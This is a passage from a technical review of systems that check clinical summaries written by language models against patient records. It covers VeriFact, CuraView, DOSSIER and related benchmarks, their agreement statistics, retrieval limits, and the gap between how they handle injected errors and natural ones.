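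Contradictions can be counted separately from missing facts, as they are in another part of the same suite, which tests answers about images. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of those answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 58.8%. But the contradiction verdict also covers conflicts with common knowledge, so these figures combine contradictions of the source with knowledge errors.

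## VeriFact: checking each claim against the patient's notes

The judge models in FACTS Grounding give one verdict on a whole response, so you can't tell from a failing grade which claim was wrong. VeriFact, a system from Stanford, searches the patient's notes for evidence on each claim and gives each claim its own verdict. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues described it in the preprint *VeriFact* in January 2025, and the journal NEJM AI published the study that December.

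An earlier tool, FActScore, popularized this approach of splitting a text into claims and verifying each one. *MedScore* (2025) adapts it to medical answers and can check claims against passages from a medical library. VeriFact uses the patient's own notes instead, so it checks for errors about the patient rather than about medicine.

### From summary to verdict

VeriFact works in four steps:

1. It splits the summary into claims. These can be whole sentences or "atomic claims", short statements that each assert one thing.
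2. It splits every note in the chart in the same way. The results, which VeriFact calls facts, go into a database with the type and date of the note they came from.
3. For each claim, a search program finds facts with similar words or a similar meaning. A second model, the reranker, reads the claim next to each fact and sorts the facts by relevance. VeriFact keeps up to 50.
4. A judge model reads the claim and these facts, answers Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and gives a short reason.

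In the preprint, Llama 3.1 70B extracts the atomic claims and judges them. Its instructions are to label a claim Supported if the facts fully support it, Not Addressed if the facts do not deal with it, and Not Supported in all other cases, including when the facts support only part of the claim. It must also treat the facts as correct.

The paper illustrates these steps with a summary that a model wrote about a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. One of the summary's six sentences reads, "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and intubation means inserting a breathing tube.

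VeriFact split this sentence into two claims, one that septic shock was the reason for the vasopressors and one that it was the reason for the tube. For the claim about the tube, the search returned nursing notes recording that staff had intubated the man for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. The judge labeled the claim Not Supported, and its explanation gave the procedure as the real reason.

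### Agreement with clinicians

The test used 100 patients from MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same Boston hospital as the notes Hegselmann and colleagues used. Each patient had two summaries of the same hospital stay, one written by a doctor and one written by Llama 3.1 70B from the notes. Splitting both summaries into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims gave 13,290 claims in the preprint and 13,070 in the published version.

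Three clinicians labeled each claim after searching the patient's notes, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written the claim. In total, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling, or about two and a half minutes per label. A majority vote settled most claims. All three clinicians disagreed on 478 claims, which two more physicians then reviewed, with a third physician breaking any tie.

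| Source and type of claim | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the settled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summary, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model's summary, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor's summary, atomic claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Doctor's summary, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

The published version reports a higher best result, 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). It also includes tests of judge models from other families, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, according to the 2026 data release (*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues).

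VeriFact was level with the clinicians on atomic claims and eight percentage points ahead on sentences. The preprint suggests that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on atomic claims.

The comparison is also uneven because each clinician is scored on agreement with one other clinician, whereas VeriFact is scored on agreement with the majority, in which individual slips tend to cancel out. A fourth clinician would probably agree with the majority more often than with any one colleague. In a simplified model with two verdicts and equally careful clinicians, the fourth would match the majority on 88.5% to 93% of atomic claims and 84.7% to 90% of sentences. VeriFact's result is at the bottom of the range for atomic claims but still above the range for sentences. Both results are the best from 72 settings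 tried on the same claims, so they are slightly inflated.

The doctors' summaries scored lower because, as in Hegselmann and colleagues' study, the doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. MIMIC-III has intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports, but no notes from ordinary wards or clinics.

High agreement can also hide poor error detection when errors are rare. Chung and colleagues report a second measure, Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance:

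AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E), where E = ½ Σ π(1 − π)

Here A is the observed agreement, E is the agreement expected by chance, and π is the share of votes that each of the three verdicts received. For atomic claims from the model's summaries, A was 0.885 and AC1 was 0.88, which is possible only if at least 90% of the clinicians' votes were Supported. A program that always answered Supported would therefore have matched roughly nine in ten of the settled labels, about as many as VeriFact, while finding no errors.

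### What "Not Supported" contains

VeriFact has no separate verdict for contradictions. Under their instructions, clinicians were to mark a claim Not Supported if the record contradicted it, supported only part of it, or did not support it. In the invented chart, "takes warfarin" would be Not Supported because an order stopped the drug. "Started apixaban on 5 March for an irregular heartbeat" would also be Not Supported, because the chart confirms the start but gives no reason for it. A doctor would have to correct the first claim, but the second might well be true. Counting the contradictions in this dataset would therefore require relabeling the Not Supported claims.

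Clinicians often disagreed about which claims were Not Supported. Among atomic claims from the model's summaries that at least one of the three clinicians marked Not Supported, agreement was only 34.0%. Most of the drop from 88.5% comes from how these claims were selected, since the selection leaves out every claim that all three marked Supported. It also includes every claim that one clinician marked Not Supported and the other two marked Supported. Only one of the three possible pairs of clinicians agrees on such a claim, so its agreement is 33%.

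This effect can be strong. Suppose the record plainly supports all of 1,000 claims, but each of three clinicians mistakenly marks a random 4% of them Not Supported. Any two clinicians would agree on about 92% of the claims. About 115 claims would have at least one mistaken vote, and any two clinicians would agree on only about 33% of those, even though none of the claims was ambiguous.

With agreement at only 34%, claims that all three clinicians labeled Not Supported must have been uncommon. If all three had chosen that label for half of the selected claims and split two to one on the rest, agreement would have been 67%. Clear contradictions may have been rare in these summaries, clinicians may have had different thresholds for partial support, or one clinician may have found a note that the others missed. The agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

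VeriFact also mixes up its two negative verdicts, choosing Not Supported over Not Addressed more often than the clinicians did. When Chung and colleagues merged the two verdicts, VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians on atomic claims from doctors' summaries rose from 64.9% to 79.2%. For the model's summaries it rose only from 88.8% to 89.3%, because few of those claims had a negative label.

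In the summary about the 77-year-old man, for example, the judge marked his history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, Not Supported and his vomiting Not Addressed. It gave essentially the same reason for both, that the retrieved facts did not mention them. Those facts did describe other heart problems, which may be why the judge treated the cardiomyopathy claim as addressed.

The boundary can be unclear to people too. In one example from the judge's instructions, the claim is that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the record lists allergies to latex and cefazolin, another antibiotic. The expected answer is Not Addressed. But an allergy list, like a discharge medication list, should be complete, so a reader could reasonably take the absence of penicillin as evidence against the claim.

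A merged verdict still helps a doctor correcting a draft, who would want to check any claim the record doesn't support. But neither the merged verdict nor the share of claims that VeriFact marks Not Supported gives a contradiction rate.

### How many facts the judge sees

The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's results more than any other setting. The table shows VeriFact's agreement with the settled labels on the model's summaries when it reranked the retrieved facts and searched all the patient's admissions.

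| Facts per claim | Atomic claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 85.3% | 91.2% |
| 50 | 88.8% | 92.7% |

The search method mattered much less. With 50 facts, the simplest search, which used only similarity of meaning, reached 87.6% agreement on atomic claims, and the full method reached 88.8%. Restricting the search to the current admission lowered agreement to 83.6%.

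This is probably because the judge must be given at least one supporting fact to accept a true claim. When the search retrieved only five facts, it often missed the supporting ones, and the judge rejected a claim that the chart supported. Since clinicians considered about nine in ten of these claims Supported, much of the 18-point gain on atomic claims must have come from fewer false alarms. The totals do not show how much better VeriFact became at catching false claims.

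Hardware limits kept the researchers from trying more than 50 facts, and the results for atomic claims were still improving at that point. Larger charts would probably need more facts. The patients in this test had a median of 25 notes, averaging about 375 words each. The doctors' summaries yielded about one atomic claim per seven words. At that rate, a chart with 25 notes contains about 1,400 facts, and 50 is nearly 4% of them. The median chart in the Stanford benchmark by Cahoon and colleagues has 400 notes. If those notes were the same length, the chart would contain more than 20,000 facts, and 50 would be about 0.2% of them.

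### When the search misses the stop order

If VeriFact's search misses the evidence for a true claim, it raises a false alarm, which a clinician can dismiss after checking the chart. If the search misses the evidence against a false claim, VeriFact may label the claim Supported, which gives the clinician less reason to check. Hospitals that run similar checks on live systems face the same problem.

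In the invented summary, the claim "the patient takes warfarin" closely matches the admission list, so the list and every note that copies it would rank near the top. VeriFact removes exact duplicates but keeps slightly reworded ones, so versions of the admission list could fill many of the 50 places. A note containing "warfarin stopped" would probably still appear because it names the drug, but one containing "blood thinner held" or "changed to apixaban" might not.

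In the set-up that Chung and colleagues tested, VeriFact searched only clinical notes, not orders or laboratory results, so it could not have retrieved the stop order itself. It could have found the stop, or the creatinine of 2.3, only if someone had also written it in a note.

The risk is greater if the system that writes the summary uses a similar search, because both systems could then miss the same entry. It might help to search separately for any change to a drug named in the claim, or to link related facts in a graph, as CuraView does.

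### Old notes that support false claims

Even if the search finds the stop order, the judge may not give it enough weight. It would receive several facts that list warfarin and one that records the stop order, along with an instruction to treat them all as correct. VeriFact has no conflict policy for choosing between them, since the judge's instructions do not tell it to prefer the newest entry or specify the date on which a claim should hold.

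Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact can retrieve an error from an older note and treat it as true, even if clinicians corrected it in newer notes. Searching every admission improved agreement overall, but it also gives the judge more outdated facts.

Dates could help the judge resolve this if it used them. Chung and colleagues compared a list of facts sorted by relevance with a dated list in chronological order. With 50 facts, the dated list did better on atomic claims (88.8% against 86.0%) and slightly worse on sentences (92.1% against 92.7%). They concluded that the judge was insensitive to the facts' order and dates. This matters for medication status, though it may do little harm with most claims.

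The order of the facts could still change an individual verdict. One claim attributed a patient's altered mental state to taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. Given seven facts sorted by relevance, the judge returned Not Supported because the notes pointed to an infection. Given the same facts in chronological order, it returned Supported and cited a nurse's note that the patient had taken Ambien instead of methadone. That note does not link the Ambien to the patient's mental state.

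### Splitting text into claims

Some errors arise when VeriFact splits the text, before the search begins. Sentences are a poor unit for doctors' notes, which contain instructions, questions and fragments. In doctors' summaries, 19.8% of sentences did not make a clear statement that could be true or false, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims from the same summaries.

A sentence also receives a single verdict, however many claims it contains. The sentence about septic shock is Not Supported because it gives the wrong reason for intubation, although the part about vasopressors is right. If the judge's verdicts on the atomic claims are correct, the same errors leave four of the six sentences in that summary fully supported (67%), but 27 of the 30 atomic claims (90%).

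But splitting text into atomic claims can introduce errors. One summary listed four kinds of test, including an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and then reported no sign of three conditions, including orbital cellulitis (an infection around the eye). The model split this into claims that included "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis," which is nonsensical because a heart scan can't detect an eye infection. Four tests and three conditions allow twelve such pairs, and the summary's writer probably meant only a few of them. Checking the others doesn't show whether the summary was right.

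Splitting the chart into atomic claims can also put a doctor's suspicion from a note into the database as a fact, because the extraction instructions allow a hypothesis to count as a claim. The judge must then treat the suspicion as correct.

In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) studied splitting by itself, using four models to split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into facts. For discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama-3 8B produced 0.60. An error rate per claim therefore depends partly on which model did the splitting.

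The facts that the stronger models extracted from notes were usually accurate but incomplete. For discharge summaries, the notes supported 97% of GPT-4o's facts, but those facts fully covered only 79% of the sentences in the notes. GPT-4o also did this grading, so the results may favor its own output. In a separate expert review of 20 sets of facts, only one set captured everything in its note. The experts judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, compared with 96% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45% for Llama-3 8B. Some sets from long notes contained more than 200 facts and still omitted information.

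VeriFact never checks a false claim if splitting drops it from the summary. If splitting drops the line in a note that records stopping warfarin, no search can find it, however many facts the judge is given. Munnangi and colleagues did not test splitting with Llama 3.1 70B, the model VeriFact used, and newer models probably miss less. A developer could estimate the loss by sampling notes that record stopping a drug and counting how many of those records reach the database.

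## CuraView: grading conflicts with a graph of the record

VeriFact's Not Supported verdict covers both claims that the chart contradicts and claims that it supports only in part. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives contradictions their own grade. The system checks a discharge summary sentence by sentence against a graph of the patient's record.

### Seven error types and four grades

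CuraView sorts errors into seven types:

| Type | What conflicts with the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A disease or its status | Pneumonia becomes tuberculosis |
| Medication | A drug's name, dose, frequency or status | Aspirin 81 mg becomes 325 mg |
| Test result | A laboratory value or a scan finding | Blood glucose of 96 becomes 196 |
| Value | A vital sign or other measurement | Blood pressure of 120/80 becomes 180/120 |
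| Time | A date, a duration or the order of events | Admission on 5 January becomes 15 January |
| Negation | Whether something is present or absent | "No history of diabetes" becomes "history of diabetes" |
| Invented fact | Nothing, because the record does not mention it | An appendectomy that never took place |

An invented fact is an unsupported claim. The other six types are contradictions, and one sentence can contain several.

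Each sentence also receives a grade from E1 to E4. If s is the sentence and C is the evidence retrieved for it, the grade is:

- E4 (contradiction) if conflict(s, C) = 1
- E3 (no support) if conflict(s, C) = 0 and support(s, C) < τ
- E2 (weak support) if support(s, C) ≥ τ and explicit(s, C) = 0
- E1 (strong support) if support(s, C) ≥ τ and explicit(s, C) = 1

Here conflict is 1 if the evidence contradicts the sentence, support measures how strongly the evidence backs it, and τ is the minimum level of support. Explicit is 1 if the record states the fact outright. For example, if the record shows long-term treatment with metformin but contains no diagnosis of diabetes, "has diabetes" gets a grade of E2.

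The paper gives no value for τ and no method for calculating support. In practice, a language model compares the sentence with the evidence and chooses a grade, so the formula mainly sets the order of the decisions. Software then checks the answer for consistency. For instance, a sentence flagged as an error must have a grade of E3 or E4, and an E4 must cite the conflicting entry.

For the invented patient's discharge on 7 March, the grades should be:

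| Sentence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctors started apixaban on 5 March" | E1 | The order records it |
| "The patient is at risk of blood clots" | E2 | The drugs imply it, but the chart gives no diagnosis |
| "The patient has asthma" | E3 | The chart has no evidence either way |
| "Apixaban is a vitamin K antagonist" | E3 | The chart does not cover how drugs work |
| "The patient takes warfarin" | E4 | An order stopped it on 3 March |
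| "Creatinine peaked at 1.1" | E4 | A later result was 2.3 |
| "Doctors switched the patient to apixaban on 3 March" | E4 | Apixaban started on 5 March |

The knowledge error about apixaban gets the same grade as the asthma claim, although one is certainly false and the other may be true.

The order of the decisions matters for warfarin. The admission list explicitly supports "takes warfarin", so the sentence would get an E1 if the system did not look for conflicts first. But looking for conflicts first can also produce a wrong grade. "The patient no longer takes warfarin" is true at discharge but conflicts with the admission list, so a judge model that ignored dates could give both sentences an E4.

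### From chart to graph

CuraView builds its graph with GraphRAG, a Microsoft method that converts documents into linked facts before searching them. A language model extracts nine kinds of node from the record, including diagnoses, medications, tests, results and procedures. The graph connects them with ten kinds of link, such as "prescribed", "result of" and "contraindicated with".

To check a sentence, the system gathers the 20 nodes closest to it in meaning, their direct neighbors, and written summaries of clusters of related nodes. The judge model reads these along with the sentence.

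Links in a graph could help find entries about stopped drugs that a text search like VeriFact's might miss. Software could start at warfarin and follow links to the stop order, its date and the replacement drug, whatever words the notes used. This works only if the model that built the graph linked these entries.

None of the ten kinds of link in CuraView's graph records that a drug was stopped, and none of the nine kinds of node is a date. Ye and colleagues list timestamped links as future work. Their definition of a medication error includes the wrong status, but their examples of injected medication errors change only the drug's name or dose.

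Other graphs do store this information. For each link, the one in *ClinicalBench* stores both when the fact held and when it entered the record. It also labels facts as past, current or future. If a doctor pasted the admission list into a note on 6 March, the graph could record that the entry was new but described a treatment that had ended on 3 March. However, *ClinicalBench* attributes its improvement in answering questions to matching the search to the type of question, and treats the stored times as a basis for that matching.

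*Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* (2026), from Vanderbilt University, provides better evidence for questions about time. Its graph links each event to a timestamp and a source in the record. In checking how two events were related in time, the method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false relations) of 78.6%, 26.9 percentage points above the best comparable method. Its advantage was only 4.9 points in checking whether a drug had caused an adverse event.

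### Results on 50 patients

Ye and colleagues used the records of 250 emergency patients from the Boston hospital that also supplied the notes for VeriFact's test. They had a language model rewrite some sentences in each patient's hospital course to add errors of the seven types. They told it to keep the errors medically plausible, which ruled out a blood pressure of 500/300, for example.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on sentences from 200 patients, and tested it on 1,103 sentences from the other 50. They compared it with Qwen3-Plus, a larger commercial model without this training. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R).

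| Judge model and evidence | Recall, contradictions | Precision, contradictions | F1, contradictions | F1, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, graph | 43.0% | 77.9% | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on all examples, graph | 74.8% | 86.7% | 0.803 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on filtered examples, graph | 90.9% | 76.5% | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-Plus, graph | 74.5% | 84.2% | 0.791 | 0.658 |
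| Qwen3-Plus, ordinary text search | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-Plus, comparing answers to questions | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.631 |

The best version found ten of every eleven contradictions, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Fine-tuning raised F1 for contradictions from 0.554 to 0.831, but raised F1 for all errors only from 0.777 to 0.823. Before fine-tuning, the model found 75% of all errors. It probably detected many contradictions but graded them E3, so much of the gain may have come from learning to use the grades.

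CuraView's reported advantage over ordinary text search was 0.192, but that figure compares a fine-tuned model's score on contradictions with an untrained model's score on all errors. When Qwen3-Plus judged all errors in both cases, the graph's advantage was 0.019, so the graph itself seems to have added little on this test.

A badly built graph did much worse, though. With GraphRAG's standard prompts, one patient's record became 240 nodes in seven disconnected pieces, including three nodes for the patient. Ye and colleagues wrote new prompts that merged duplicates and grouped individual blood tests into panels, which left 58 connected nodes. F1 rose 43%, from 0.553 to 0.791. This test compared two graphs, so it doesn't show that a graph is better than a text search.

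The small size of the records may explain why the graph had so little advantage. According to the averages in the paper, a typical patient's graph has about 28 nodes, all connected to the node for the patient. Retrieving 20 nodes and their neighbors would give the judge nearly everything. Links should matter more in a chart with hundreds of notes, but the study did not test one.

CuraView was much worse at naming the type of error. After fine-tuning, F1 was 0.594 for medication errors, 0.482 for test results, 0.154 for negation and 0.111 for invented facts. Time errors were the only type that did not improve (0.632 before and 0.625 after). A clinician using the system should probably ignore the type it names and look at the evidence it cites.

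### What injection may have made easier

The detector may have had access to the original version of each altered sentence. The records come from a competition in which teams generated sections of discharge summaries. Stanford AIMI's *Discharge Me!* (2024) explains that the organizers left those sections in the full text of each summary and told teams to remove them before using the text as input. Ye and colleagues do not say whether they removed the sections before building the graph.

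The competition data include no separate tables of hospital drugs or laboratory results, so the graph's facts about them probably came from the same text. If that text still contained the original sentence, the detector could have compared "aspirin 325 mg" with the "aspirin 81 mg" it replaced, which is much easier than checking a new summary against scattered notes.

The choice of sentences may also have helped. The generator altered only sentences that contained a checkable fact and were neither too simple nor too complex. A statement that combines results from several days, such as "creatinine peaked at 1.1", might not have qualified.

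The same generator produced the errors for both training and testing, so the detector could have learned the generator's patterns, such as which wrong doses it tends to insert, instead of how to check statements against the record. Ye and colleagues reply that the detector never saw the generator's notes on what it had changed, and that a manual review of a sample agreed with about 97% of the labels. The review is good evidence that the labels are accurate, but it doesn't show that natural errors resemble the injected ones.

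*HalluPeer* (2026), a study of errors in scientific peer reviews, gives some reason for optimism. Detectors trained on errors injected by one model did almost as well when other models injected the test errors. One detector also found all 20 natural errors in 1,161 real reviews. But its false alarm rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms if the researchers calculated the rate per review.

CuraView's precision also depends on the proportion of errors in the test set. Ye and colleagues do not report this proportion, but the generator's default rewriting ratio is 40%. If 40% of the test sentences contained a contradiction, the published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 19% of the rest.

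Natural errors are much less common. In *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, two clinicians marked 32 and 28 of 465 sentences as hallucinated (about 7% and 6%). Contradictions alone would be rarer. Even if 6% of sentences contained one, the detector's precision would drop from 76.5% to about 24%, assuming its error rates stayed the same.

The mix of errors would also change. Ye and colleagues ran the detector on 154 sentences that Meditron-7B, an open medical model, had written about 25 patients. It flagged 45, labeling 38 as invented facts and 7 as contradictions. In the training examples, only 188 of 4,042 errors were invented facts.

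No clinician checked the 45 flags, so some of the "invented" facts may be true. In another example from the paper, the detector flagged a correct statement that a patient had received fluids for dehydration, because no procedure record listed the treatment.

### Removed facts and natural errors

In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested whether success on artificial errors carries over to natural ones. They started with transcripts of consultations and the matching clinical notes, then changed the transcripts and left the notes as they were.

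A language model listed the facts in a note, selected N of them, such as knee pain, and rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of those facts. The note then contained N facts that the transcript did not support. Medical scribes checked the 570 altered transcripts and had to correct 428 lines. The researchers call the resulting dataset Leave-N-out.

For natural errors, four models wrote notes from the transcripts, and clinical experts labeled each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or correct. The researchers then measured the correlation between each detector's score and the number of errors in a note, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no linear relationship.

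| Detector | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE (general-purpose) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SummaC, zero-shot version (general-purpose) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore (general-purpose) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One prompt asking for the number of errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Facts from the note, checked against the full transcript by a language model | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 |
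| Facts from both texts, matched by similarity of meaning (BioBERT) | 0.42 | 0.37 |

FENICE had the highest correlation on removed facts but almost none on natural errors, which made it nearly useless on real notes. The methods that extracted facts from both texts did much better on natural errors, even though the researchers had developed them on removed facts. Artificial errors can therefore help in building a detector, but a good score on them isn't enough to show that the detector works.

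Even a correlation of 0.37 is weak, explaining about 14% of the variation in error counts. The correlation also measures only whether a detector gives higher scores to notes with more errors, so a detector could do well while flagging the wrong sentences.

The study does not report contradictions separately. Removing a fact mostly creates unsupported claims, and the count of natural errors combines hallucinations, inferences and misunderstandings. CuraView's injected contradictions might transfer better or worse.

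In *MedHal*, Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap after training detectors on a much larger set of artificial errors. They scored each detector by averaging its F1 scores for false and true statements. HallOumi-8B, a general-purpose checker, improved from 0.37 to 0.90 on their own test set of artificial errors and from 0.44 to 0.64 on natural errors from the Amazon study. Llama-3-8B rose from 0.70 to 0.90 on the artificial errors but fell from 0.54 to 0.52 on the natural ones.

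The gap remained when medical students inserted the mistakes into clinical notes by hand. Both trained models scored 0.98 on those notes.

General-purpose detectors sometimes work on clinical text. FaithLens, which Lamarche and colleagues gave no medical training, had the best score of any detector, 0.70, on the natural errors from the Amazon study. But it scored only 0.41 on the patient summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues annotated, where it had to decide whether a whole summary contained any error. A hospital would therefore need to test a detector on the kind of document it planned to check.

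### A fairer test

*Mycelium*, a review of such tests (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), points out that natural errors are closer to real use but harder to control. A fair test of CuraView would have several current models write summaries from records with the original summary removed. Clinicians would then look for errors without seeing the detector's flags and label contradictions separately from unsupported claims.

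More than one clinician would have to read each summary. In a second set of 228 sentences in *CARE*, one clinician marked 12 as hallucinated and another marked 6, but they agreed on only 4.

The test would also need roughly 35 contradictions to measure a recall near 90% to within ten percentage points. Clinicians in the preference-training study found 8 contradictions in 20 summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, so about 90 such summaries might be enough. A better model would make fewer errors, so the test would need more summaries.

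The correct sentences in a test also matter, because they determine the number of false alarms. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) examined 75 false alarms that remained after reviewers settled disagreements over a set of clinical notes. Most came from accepted ways of summarizing, such as paraphrasing a patient's account or recording a normal examination in standard wording. A test built from lightly edited originals could contain too few sentences of this kind.

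To measure what the graph contributes, researchers should test the same fine-tuned judge with the graph and with ordinary text search results. The test should include long charts with drugs that doctors stopped, paused and restarted, and should state the date on which each claim is meant to hold. Reviewers who checked a sample of examples in *MedHal* rejected some labels on statements that were true at one point in a patient's care but false at the time they implied.

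## Checking numbers and dates by rule and database query

VeriFact and CuraView both use a judge model for the final verdict. When a claim is about a laboratory value, a dose or a date, ordinary code can compare it with the record instead, and it always gives the same answer for the same query and data. A language model can still translate the claim into a database query.

### From a claim to a query

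Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024), in *DOSSIER*, describe such a system from Amazon, designed to check doctors' claims about intensive care patients. It keeps each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and admission diagnoses in tables, with a time for every entry. It checks a claim in four steps:

1. Tagging programs find the medical terms in the claim and give each one a code from a standard vocabulary, so that "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" get the same code.
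2. A language model receives the claim, the codes and the column headings of the tables. It writes a query in SQL, the usual language for searching databases, and states how many rows would make the claim true or false.
3. A local computer runs the query on the patient's tables and on a table of general medical facts, such as "warfarin is a blood thinner".
4. Code counts the rows that come back and works out the verdict.

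The language model receives the claim but never the record, so a hospital can use a commercial model without sending it the chart. However, a claim taken from a patient's summary can also be sensitive.

If n is the number of rows, l and u are the lower and upper limits, and p is the verdict (True or False) that applies between them, the rule is:

- Not enough information, if n = 0
- p, if n is at least 1 and l ≤ n ≤ u
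- The opposite of p, otherwise

For "the patient received a vasodilator at least twice", l is 2, u is infinite and p is True, so a result with exactly one row makes the claim False. An empty result never makes a claim False, because staff may have given a drug without recording it. DOSSIER therefore can't refute a simple claim that a patient received a drug or confirm that a patient did not.

The test used 4,250 claims about 100 hospital admissions. Zhang and colleagues wrote 20 claim templates, filled them with random drugs, tests and values, and wrote a query for each template by hand to establish the right answers. The right answer was "not enough information" for half of the claims, True for 40% and False for 10%.

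| Method | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DOSSIER | Claude 2 | 78.6% |
| DOSSIER | Claude Instant 1 | 70.5% |
| DOSSIER | CodeLlama 13B | 65.8% |
| Always "not enough information" | None | 50% |
| Direct prompting with the record | MedAlpaca 7B | 46.7% |
| Direct prompting with the record | Asclepius 13B | 39.3% |
| Direct prompting with the record | Llama 2 7B | 32.8% |
| Direct prompting with the record | ClinicalCamel 13B | 32.5% |

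Privacy rules kept the researchers from giving patient records to Claude 2, so the gap between it and the directly prompted models partly reflects a difference in size. In a fairer comparison, CodeLlama with DOSSIER beat the two directly prompted models of the same size by at least 26 percentage points. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and a current model reading the tables directly would probably do much better than they did.

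DOSSIER with Claude 2, run without the table of medical facts, was right about 95.7% of simple claims, which needed one table and followed templates based on real questions from clinicians. Accuracy fell to 75.1% on claims that required two patient tables and general medical knowledge. Among these harder claims, it recognized 98% of those that the tables could not settle, but gave the right verdict on only 51% of the rest. Rewording 500 claims in more natural language lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 73.8%.

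Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 of the errors. In 34%, the taggers had missed a medical term, and in 22% the query contained a logical mistake. One query searched for heart rates of 142 or more when the claim was about rates below 142. A query like this runs normally, so a doctor would notice the mistake only by reading the rows it returned.

### Drugs active on 7 March

Suppose the hospital stores each course of a drug from the invented chart as one row in a table called drug_courses:

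| drug | started | stopped |
|---|---|---|
| warfarin | date of admission | 3 March |
| apixaban | 5 March | blank |

This query lists the drugs that were active on the day of discharge, taking the year to be 2026:

```sql
SELECT drug
FROM drug_courses
WHERE started <= '2026-03-07'
  AND (stopped IS NULL OR stopped > '2026-03-07');
```

The query returns only apixaban, however many notes still mention warfarin. This result depends on the "stopped" column. DOSSIER's drug table lacks that column and records only when each drug started. Without it, a query for warfarin would return the admission entry, and the verdict on "takes warfarin" would be True.

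Even with the column, DOSSIER's rule would treat the missing warfarin row as "not enough information". To show a contradiction, a second query has to find a warfarin course that ended on or before 7 March, and the first query has to confirm that no other course was active. This separates a drug that doctors stopped from one that the patient never took. A paused drug would need another column, because a start date and a stop date can't record a pause.

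### The right number on the wrong day

A search for the number alone would pass "creatinine peaked at 1.1", since 1.1 was the result on 1 March. DOSSIER's rule handles this claim well if the language model translates it correctly. The query should look for creatinine results above 1.1 during the stay, with p set to False if it returns one or more rows. It would return the result of 2.3 from 4 March, which refutes the claim and shows the doctor why.

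Differences in units can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Many laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L, which is the value in mg/dL multiplied by 88.4, so 2.3 mg/dL and 203 µmol/L are the same result. If the chart uses one unit and the statement uses the other, a text match would flag a correct statement. The checker needs a conversion factor for each substance (glucose has a different one) and some allowance for rounding. A creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL, given to one decimal place, could be anything from about 199 to 208 µmol/L.

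Times also need some tolerance. *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 4,101 items in clinicians' notes with the hospital's database and found that 1,168 did not match. Of these discrepancies, 56% involved time, and 58% of those were one-hour differences, possibly caused by the record system. About a third of all the discrepancies were therefore one-hour differences, which a strict checker would report as errors.

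Their annotators allowed a day either side of an approximate time such as "shortly after discharge". If a discharge summary gave no time, they searched the whole stay. An undated "creatinine 1.1" would therefore pass if any creatinine result from the stay was 1.1, even in a list that readers would take to be the latest results.

When a query returned nothing, the annotators removed its conditions one at a time to locate the mismatch. In the invented chart, a search for a creatinine of 1.1 on 7 March finds no row. Removing the date returns the result from 1 March, so the summary has the right value but the wrong date. A doctor could correct the summary more easily with this information than with only the label "not supported".

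### Separate tests for each conflict

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that checks a summary against the source record without using a generative model. The module uses rules and a program that recognizes medical terms to split both texts into claims, each with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. An encoder, a smaller neural network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, pairs each claim in the summary with the most similar claim in the record. The module then applies six tests.

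| Test | Fails when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The value or unit differs | Creatinine of 1.2 in the summary and 2.1 in the record |
| Negation | One text asserts what the other denies | "No evidence of pneumonia" and "treated for pneumonia" |
| Time | Two events are in a different order | Removal of a breathing tube before a transfer instead of after it |
| Mutual exclusion | Two claims in the summary can't both hold at the same time | Nothing by mouth, and eating a regular diet |
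| Implication | The summary lacks an expected consequence | Pneumonia with no mention of antibiotics |
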